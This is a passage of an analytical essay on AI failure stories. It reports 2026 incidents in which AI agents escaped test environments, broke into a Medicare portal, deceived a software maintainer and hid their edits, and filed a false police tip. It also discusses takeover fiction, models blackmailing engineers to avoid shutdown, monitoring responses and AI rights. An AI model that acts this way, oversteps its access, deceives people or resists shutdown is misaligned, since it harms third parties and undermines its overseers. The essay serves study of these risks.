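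The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month, while running a security challenge 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

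| Incident | When it happened | When the tester noticed | When the public learned of the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July, with related activity from May | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | from April | late July | 30 July |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

All three cases were disclosed within about a week and a half of discovery. In the first two, most of the delay came from failing to notice or understand the problem. Other cases took longer to become public. On 20 July, OpenAI described a pre-release model that it had paused after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By 16 October, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses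 four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

Outsiders could check only part of the Hugging Face story. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed signals of May and June. Anthropic later gave METR more time, initially eight weeks, and access to records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents.

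### What changed afterwards

The companies did respond. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. It now requires automated monitoring of what its stronger models write as they reason, both in training and in tests where they can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

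Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped riskier training exercises for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it added a monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test and required partners to confirm that their challenges can be solved. In October, after reporting that Claude had submitted real forms and got around restrictions on real websites, the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building monitors that can stop a test while it is running.

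These responses support the commenter who thought that companies might react without waiting for governments. The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to search its own records, though it had not happened at Anthropic. But not every precaution was a response to an incident. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay.

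Soares's doubts were mainly about governments, and the events of 2026 have done less to resolve those doubts. The disclosures rattled policymakers, according to The Record, but the proposed American ban on superintelligence has not become law. The incidents also fall short of the strict standard for a convincing warning, and are the ambiguous kind that *Preparing for a warning shot* describes. OpenAI's agents subverted security measures, but they seem to have been trying to cheat on a test. AISI could not be sure when its agent understood that its targets were real. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, although it misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed.

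The incidents also complicate Christiano's argument, because OpenAI did not catch the small failures in time and a medium-sized one followed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning. The alert of 27 June illustrates this, since staff had the crucial facts and let the test continue.

Future events may fit his argument better, now that companies are adding more monitors. Anthropic changed its training monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it, which suggests that the company takes the problem in Christiano's 2021 story seriously. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) describes a replay of the attack on the software project. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often,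 but their output was also more likely to include claims that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be real and some may come from models recognising a test.

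## What about failures that fall short of catastrophe?

People tend to treat incidents like those of 2026 as signs of something worse to come, and smaller failures play the same role in the failure stories. Karnofsky's faulty service bots, the Ponzi scheme in Christiano's 2021 story and the lost jobs in *AI 2027* all lead to something much larger. None of these stories ends with a society that simply gets worse and stays that way.

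In *What failure looks like*, people get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going well. Disaster follows only because people eventually lose the ability to correct the system. If they kept that ability, the harm would be lasting but limited, such as police hiding complaints and advisers persuading investors that their money is doing good.

The other alternative is an ending in which many small harms together leave a country less trusting and worse governed, though none of them is bad enough to provoke much of a response. Researchers disagree about how far such a decline could go.

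### Do small harms add up to a large one?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University thinks smaller failures could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls an existential risk decisive if one abrupt event would cause the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. She calls it accumulative if lesser disruptions would gradually weaken society until some triggering event caused a permanent collapse. She is also disputing the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

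In the accumulative case, several AI systems each cause problems in one part of society, such as banking or the news. These problems spread through particular connections between the parts and make one another worse, and each leaves society less able to correct the next. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

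Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed by disrupting economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but it doesn't show that the damage is permanent. Her scenario also depends heavily on the blackout, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Kasirzadeh leaves it to later work to find the thresholds and test the idea in simulations. She also allows for a weaker version that is easier to defend, in which accumulated harms are catastrophic but not existential.

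Christiano and Critch had already written stories in which losses accumulate gradually, and Kasirzadeh's version also ends in collapse. It adds a reason to watch the small harms themselves, through a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI far below human level can be an existential risk factor by changing who holds power and making information less reliable. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, without necessarily causing one. Their standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push the countries involved towards weapons that would.

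The belief that America and China are in an AI race could discourage cooperation on other dangers, whether or not it is accurate. Governments also struggle to regulate companies that their citizens rely on every day. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

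The weak point of this argument is that AI might also reduce the same risks, for instance by helping people detect a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this and say they are not trying to work out the net effect. Their paper therefore establishes that the harmful routes exist, but not that AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

### Can ordinary institutions cope?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with people staying in control, and they doubt that a sudden leap to superintelligence is likely. If they are right, harms such as discrimination, job losses and the decline of a free press deserve more attention than an AI takeover. Most of the remedies are familiar,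 such as regulation and making society more resilient.

This depends on institutions responding in time. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak observes that governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 and slowly to climate change. He suspects that AI may be more like climate change, because its harms are diffuse and politically contested. Slow adoption helps little if institutions respond even more slowly. It also offers no protection from a system that does harm before anyone adopts it, as happened in Australia in June 2026.

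In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their claim in a joint essay with Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* coauthors. The two groups agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed a strong form of artificial general intelligence within a few years, but they still disagree about how likely that is.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, no single event or cause will be to blame. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. It might involve smaller versions of the usual dangers, such as safety incidents that frighten people without killing many, or inequality that damages a democracy without destroying it. Policy might also swing between rushing AI into use and banning it, so that armies get autonomous weapons while hospitals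 go without useful tools.

In Barak's sketch of how this could happen, voters blame AI for job losses and datacentre construction slows. Companies reserve their scarce computing power for their most profitable customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only the companies and the security services have them. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

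Barak introduces the hot mess as a catch-all, so, like Hobbhahn's scenario, it is very hard to prove wrong. It still has a practical consequence, because a measure that prevents one disaster may contribute to another. In the sketch, restrictions keep AI from terrorists but start a secret arms race. Barak considers a good future more likely than any of this.

He also makes an easier claim to check, about present systems. He thinks they show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is still related to the task. The model may follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose, or push so hard to finish that it breaks rules any user would want it to keep. In his view, it does not pretend to do the task while secretly working on an unrelated goal.

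This is why Barak trusts AI monitors. He offers the idea of bounded misalignment without a precise definition and does not promise that it will hold for more capable models. He also worries about AI that helps to build its successors. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink over the generations, because staying exactly level would be a strange coincidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each generation were 10% more misaligned than the last, the twentieth successor would be almost seven times as misaligned as the original. If each were 10% less misaligned, it would be about an eighth as misaligned.

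### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent, an internal model without the safeguards of the company's public products, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It retrieved public and non-public files, read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

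The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the data were aggregated statistics and that the agent had not reached any individual's medical records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. It then waited four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could provide a detailed account.

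The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

Albanese announced a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal and whether existing laws are adequate. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

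### The false murder tip

On 18 July Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, which the model filled in and submitted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

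Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The false tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, so it seems not to have harmed the case. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), they also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

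Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September and told the police nine days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or got round a fee for data. The company rated all of these much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July. It briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

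| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company found out | by 12 August | 28 September |
| The company told the agency affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| The public found out | 24 September | 9 October |

In both cases, the company took longer to notice the problem than to report it to the agency afterward. But once it had noticed, OpenAI waited about three times as long as Anthropic did to report it.

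### Did the models stay on task?

The Medicare breach fits Barak's claim well. The agent was looking for figures on medical spending and broke into a system that had them. The police tip also fits, but it is a poor test of the claim, because the model's task was to make up something to do on a web page, and almost anything it did there would be related to that task.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That describes the Medicare agent better than the tip Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted, since nothing was blocking Haiku. Its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, but it should not have submitted one this sensitive, and it invented a witness. Models that stay on task can evidently fail in quite different ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another.

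Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic found that in its earlier security incidents the models never stopped attempting their assigned exercises, and sometimes tried to end them. But Anthropic has also described models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. If models also behave this way outside tests, the bound is looser than Barak suggests. The incidents that companies discover are also a biased sample, because they exclude any model that hid an unrelated goal well. Barak accepts that such a model would be hard to detect, which is why he wants monitoring throughout training.

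Even if misalignment is bounded, the harm from a failure can vary widely. Barak himself warns that bounded failures could be extremely harmful as AI takes on more important work. The Medicare agent did little damage mainly because the server held statistics.

### What would a story that ended here teach?

A story that ended with the Medicare email would have unusual characters, including a security team with a backlog of billions of runs and an agency that checked an inbox once a day. Its readers would learn to ask how soon a company must report a failure, whom it must tell and whether anyone has broken the law. Takeover stories rarely raise these questions because the courts that could answer them no longer exist by the end.

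Such a story would also show who is harmed. Most takeover stories harm everyone, so it hardly matters how the harm is divided. The Philadelphia police and the victim's family had not chosen to take part in Anthropic's test. One false tip in a spam folder does them very little harm, but thousands of plausible ones would waste detectives' time, and a stricter filter might discard a tip from a real witness. Such harm could continue for years without bringing society anywhere near collapse.

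The remedies would also be undramatic. Anthropic could have told the model not to submit forms, and a law could set a deadline for reporting. Australia's institutions responded with an inquiry and plans for a law, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor up to a point. But both government bodies learned what had happened to them only because a company searched its own records and decided to tell them.

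## Do the stories consider what the AI experiences?

When an AI system fails, it might be harmed along with the people it affects, if it has experiences or interests that count morally. Failure stories seldom raise this possibility, although several describe an AI's thoughts at length.

A writer needs to give an AI reasoning and motives to explain what it does next, but these aren't enough to show whether it can be harmed. A chess program does something like reasoning when it compares moves and picks the most promising one, but hardly anyone thinks losing hurts it.

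### Thoughts without losses

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the trouble starts when a model named HQU forms the concept of being an agent in a world. "HQU now has an I," Gwern writes. HQU begins to reason about itself in an inner monologue, notices how closely its situation matches that of the villain Clippy, and puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001%. A Clippy that seized control of its own scoring system would earn an astronomical reward, so even that tiny chance makes HQU more inclined to do what Clippy would do. HQU then treats its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy, and its estimate rises to 0.1%. Once it has hacked its way out, it is certain that it is Clippy.

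Gwern gives Clippy something like feelings. Clippy fears that spies are already hunting it, and its upgraded successors pity the original for being so stupid. The narrator then insists, with mock solemnity, that the machine has no consciousness and only "fake-thinks", before adding in brackets that the deaths are real. The joke is aimed at people who dismiss the danger because they believe a machine cannot truly think. Clippy's victims die whether or not it feels anything, and the story leaves open whether it does.

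Another AI in the story, a supercomputer called LevAIthan at a national laboratory, detects the threat and tries to warn its overseers. Gwern compares this warning to a scream. Clippy arranges LevAIthan's destruction, which the narrator calls a pity because such supercomputers are rare.

Clymer's story also shows readers the plans its AI hides from the company. As with Clippy, these thoughts are there to explain a takeover.

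None of the four stories in the first table treats harm to an AI as a loss. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, humanity is saved when Agent-4 is shut down. Such a loss isn't central to the plots of the other six stories either. Some of the writers had thought about the question, however. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious simulated minds and mistreats them, but he keeps it separate from his takeover story, much as Karnofsky does with digital people.

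### The case for taking AI welfare seriously

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future. Their first argument draws on several scientific theories that tie consciousness to particular ways of processing information, such as a shared "workspace" that makes information available to many parts of the mind at once. If one of those theories is right, engineers could build a conscious system, perhaps without meaning to. Their second argument is that a system with agency, meaning one that forms plans and pursues its own goals, might have interests that others can respect or frustrate, even if it feels nothing.

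Long, Sebo and colleagues don't claim that any current system is conscious, and the argument doesn't require it. They worry both that people will neglect systems that matter morally and that people will devote a lot of care to systems that don't. The neglect could be on a very large scale, because a company can run a million copies of a model.

They ask AI companies to acknowledge that the issue is serious, start assessing their systems for relevant features, and prepare policies for treating such systems appropriately. They had seen little or no such effort until shortly before they wrote.

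Anthropic has since done some of each of the three. It announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, the company states that it is very uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

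These measures cost little, which is sensible when nobody knows whether AI models experience anything. They are also partly meant to improve safety. Anthropic preserved old models partly because Claude had sometimes acted badly in tests to avoid being replaced, and a model that expects to be kept may have less reason to resist replacement. Other companies are less sympathetic. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would start campaigning for its rights.

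### Would legal rights make AI less likely to attack?

People could bargain with an AI that had something to gain or lose, and this could change the plot of a failure story. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this idea in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, people and capable AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

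Invented numbers show how such a trap works. Higher numbers are better.

| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave the AI alone** | 3 each | people 0, AI 5 |
| **People attack the AI** | people 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

If people don't attack the AI, its payoff is 5 for attacking and 3 for keeping the peace. If people do attack, its payoff is 1 for attacking and 0 for keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace.

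Salib and Goldstein propose to change the incentives to attack by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations, which also aren't human, already can. People and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and whichever side attacked the other would lose all future trades.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 15 and each year of trade is worth 1. If there is a 95% chance each year that trade will continue for another year, the expected value of trade is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 20, and peace is worth more than war. If the chance is only 80%, the expected value is 5, and war is worth more. Trust that the arrangement will last therefore matters as much as the profit from any single trade.

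According to an earlier summary of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. This fits the numbers above, because such a right gives the AI no future income to protect. Yet someone concerned about suffering would naturally start with that right, so people focused on safety and people focused on welfare may favor different laws.

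Present systems may have no experiences, which counts against giving them rights for their own sake. But this hardly affects Salib and Goldstein's argument, which only requires an AI to have goals and respond to incentives, just as corporations can keep contracts without feeling anything.

Another objection is that sympathy can be exploited. People in Karnofsky's story suspect this when an AI-rights party comes to power. An AI could claim to suffer because doing so gets it what it wants, and a company could encourage such claims to make its product harder to regulate. Rights granted for safety reasons are less vulnerable to this exploitation because they don't depend on anyone believing the AI is in pain.

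The most serious objection to giving AIs rights is that it could also give them power. An AI that owns property can save, hire people and buy more computers to run copies of itself. Critch's story of automated firms shows where this might lead. The risk would also depend on which rights AIs received next. The rescue in *AI 2027* requires people to be free to shut Agent-4 down, and a right to continued existence would have protected it from shutdown.

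In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy considers earning an honest living by setting up as an outsourcing company or trading shares, but decides against it because working with people is slow and because it wants to make sure that nobody can destroy it. Legal rights might ease the second concern, but they can't do much about the first. An AI that can defeat humanity in a week gives up very little by ending trade with people. The proposed bargain seems most useful while AI systems are strong enough to do serious damage but too weak to be confident of winning. Gwern's story skips that period almost entirely, while Christiano's and Karnofsky's spend years in it. People don't offer the AI a deal in any of the three.

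### Did safety writers help to create the villain?

Failure stories might also affect AI more directly, because language models are trained on them. Gwern's plot depends on this. The company censored politically sensitive terms in HQU's training text but overlooked the word "paperclip", so the old dialogue about Clippy remains.

In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) made a similar argument about real models. A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), and its developers then train it to answer as an assistant (post-training). When developers first did this, the model had never seen text by a real AI assistant, because none existed. The developers described the character as helpful, honest and harmless and left nearly everything else about it blank. Later models filled the gap with what people had since written about AI, much of it by safety researchers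 who described in detail how such an assistant would lie, scheme and turn on its makers.

In the comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist calls the existing discussion "extremely lopsided" because writers are specific and imaginative about how an AI might harm people but treat the virtues it should have as an afterthought. nostalgebraist proposes describing a good character in equal detail. Developers would be as honest as possible with the AI about what it is, and would treat its helpfulness as one trait of a whole personality. nostalgebraist remarks that a person who kept announcing that they had been raised to be "helpful" and "harmless" would make others suspect abuse.

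Some readers took the essay as a demand that researchers stop writing about misalignment. One of them, Jan, objected in *Jan's Shortform* that silence seemed worse than discussion, and that the essay made the problem worse by its own logic. nostalgebraist replied that this had never been the message, and that the text already exists, so the useful question is what to do now.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay but thought that post-training would overwhelm any such influence. He imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits", a factor of about four in the odds. He argued that post-training pushes harder by many orders of magnitude. Vivek Hebbar was not convinced that training works so neatly and thought this argument reduced the worry by half at best.

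Sam Marks, also at Anthropic, pointed out that good stories can't make up for training that rewards bad conduct. If a programming model is rewarded for rigging its tests, it learns that it is the kind of assistant that rigs tests. Users can also give a model reasons, true or false, to think that people are its enemies. Marks set aside the question of whether it is wrong to lie to AIs or put them in distressing situations. If it is wrong, that might be a reason for restraint even if the safety benefit were small.

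The writer known as janus thought that any method that depends on models never encountering certain ideas would eventually fail, and that clumsy correction could also do damage. Later models learned from the internet about Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot notorious for its hostile behaviour. If developers punished every mention of Sydney, janus argued, a model might learn to hide its resemblance to the chatbot. In janus's view, it would be better to teach the model to acknowledge Sydney and explain how it differs.

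The critics also disagreed about how much safety writers matter. Jan thought their posts were a negligible share of the text about AI. Garrett Baker answered that the people who train and test a model may influence how it understands its relationship with them far more than their share of the text would suggest.

### Testing whether the text matters

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had asked for experiments a few months before the essay appeared. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, posted under his forum name (TurnTrout, 2025), he proposed that a model trained to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals would become more likely to adopt bad goals. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

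Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial systems have. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The third was trained on ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly, which made up about 1% of its training material. The fourth got the same amount of text about AIs that behave well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

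The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Another AI model had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One question comes from the passage in which Agent-4 plans its successor. The model has to choose whether to build a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly serves the model's own.

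The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the lesson carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
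|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a very large effect that carried over to new situations. Bad examples added six points on familiar questions and nothing on new ones. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter flagged over 9% of the pretraining data and removed neutral and hopeful writing along with the warnings, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing failure stories in particular.

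Training on text about well-behaved AIs still reduced misalignment after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Without that instruction, the second model chose it 13.2% of the time. A model given the good examples only in the last 1% of its training before post-training did almost as well, at 15.2%. Models given good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average on general tests of ability.

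Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs did better after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target. However, adding the same kind of text later could cause lasting damage.

Choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and models this small can't attempt such tasks. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat each training run and measure how much the results varied by chance. They also didn't use the heavy reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that leading companies now rely on. The study therefore leaves Hubinger's prediction partly open. Ordinary post-training did not outweigh the effect of the text these models were trained on earlier, but a far more intensive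 version still might.

An Anthropic report, *Teaching Claude Why*, gives some evidence about larger models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not covered tasks that involved using tools. Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

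The company then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on invented stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The report's findings are compatible with the earlier doubts of Hubinger and Marks, who co-wrote it, since the model fell back on the old expectations where post-training had left a gap.

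Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely picked up those expectations from science fiction. They didn't train a version without science fiction, and good stories could improve a model whatever the cause of its bad behavior. Other methods worked even better. Showing the model examples of an AI refusing to misbehave and explaining its values reduced misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 3%, compared with 15% for examples without the explanations. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, did at least as well as the examples with explanations.

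This is weak evidence that failure stories make AI dangerous. The ten stories are a tiny part of a model's training data, and even training on many invented bad examples had mixed effects. There is a stronger case for writing stories in which an AI considers the misaligned action, understands its appeal and turns it down, as in many of the documents that helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Such a story needs the same temptation as a takeover story, and the writer has to understand the AI's reasons well enough to make the refusal believable.

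## Were there good reasons to leave these things out?

A writer explaining how AI could take control has little reason to describe an AI that chooses not to, and may also have good reasons to leave out terrorists, government ministers and disasters avoided by luck. Some authors stated their reasons, and their defenders can add others.

### A story about one kind of failure

Christiano limited *What failure looks like* to the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its makers want. A terrorist using an obedient AI falls outside that subject. In his 2020 summary of the post and its comments, Ben Pace likewise warned that it was not a comprehensive list of the existential risks AI may contribute to.

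In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that any single story could cover most of the risk. He listed five possibilities that Christiano had left out or barely touched:

- People use AI for propaganda so powerful that it leaves everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AIs. Each builds its own utopia, and some of these are terrible or waste most of what was possible.
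- AIs coordinate so easily that AI-run companies gain by merging. Some countries forbid this, but others let one AI run their whole economy to get ahead, and it eventually turns on humanity.
- AIs fix human values in place too early, to make merging easier or to prevent manipulation, and the values turn out to be the wrong ones.
- The sudden takeover that Christiano called a stereotype happens after all, perhaps because plenty of hardware is already waiting when researchers find the last missing idea.

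Christiano replied that the merging economy and the sudden takeover would make his scenario worse without changing its outline. He considered the other three separate problems, though aligned AI might help with them. He left out aggravating factors such as war so that readers who think war unlikely couldn't dismiss the whole danger on that ground. To reject a story set in a fairly ordinary world, they would have to say what is wrong with the central argument.

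Wei Dai did not understand this sorting. The propaganda looked to him like an extreme case of Christiano's own worry about machines that pursue whatever people can measure, and the merging like a separate problem. He asked what anyone should do differently depending on the category, and the thread contains no answer.

He had also misread the post at first. He took "failure" to mean any failure to prevent AI risk and missed the sentence that narrows it, partly because of a formatting bug on another site. He worried that a vivid story about one risk would leave readers thinking it was the main or only one, unless its author strongly emphasized that there were others. *AI 2027* may have had this problem, since according to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, people broadly took it as a recommendation despite its disclaimer.

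Alignment failure stories had good reason to leave out misuse and AI welfare, which fall outside their subject. They had less reason to leave out governments and near misses, because how people respond to misaligned AI is part of what happens when alignment fails.

### Defeating capable people

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov suggests that many well-known stories assume capable humans in order to persuade sceptics, who think that people acting sensibly would stop a dangerous AI. If an AI can beat a careful company and an alert government, it can presumably beat careless ones too.

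In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they made the fictional company Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. They also chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of Sable's expansion from those they found plausible.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano made society more competent than he expected it to be, and he also simplified the technical side. His AI systems keep trying to make things look good to people, as they were trained to, and don't acquire unrelated goals. He cared most about outer alignment and wanted a simpler story.

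However, a story written this way is a poor forecast. If the defenders are capable, only a very strong AI can defeat them, so the disaster can't happen until such an AI exists. Kendiukhov thinks this gives readers a false sense of security about weaker systems. Readers may also overlook easy protections against simple blunders.

One commenter on his post pointed out that incompetence could limit the damage too, because AI development depends on many things working. They imagined AIs that are good at finding security holes but bad at writing secure code. In this scenario, scams and viruses make the internet almost unusable, and hidden flaws in machine-learning software let attackers steal computing power. People go back to paper and ink, chip production mostly stops, and AI progress stops with it. That would be a lasting failure short of catastrophe, and a writer who assumes competent institutions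 is unlikely to think of it.

The hard case is therefore useful for judging whether AI could win, but not for estimating what will probably happen. It suits Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they aren't making a prediction, better than it would suit Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who are making one.

### Permanent losses and recoverable ones

Writers might also concentrate on takeover because people could recover from most other disasters. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure averages over futures in which people succeed at alignment and futures in which they fail. He thought the worst possible failure would bring the loss close to 100%. He added that humanity can't take many 20% losses before it has no potential left; five in a row would leave about a third of it.

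A harm that was certain to happen but reduced the future's value by only 1% would be a tenth as large as Christiano's lower figure. A writer with time for one story could reasonably choose to write about the takeover.

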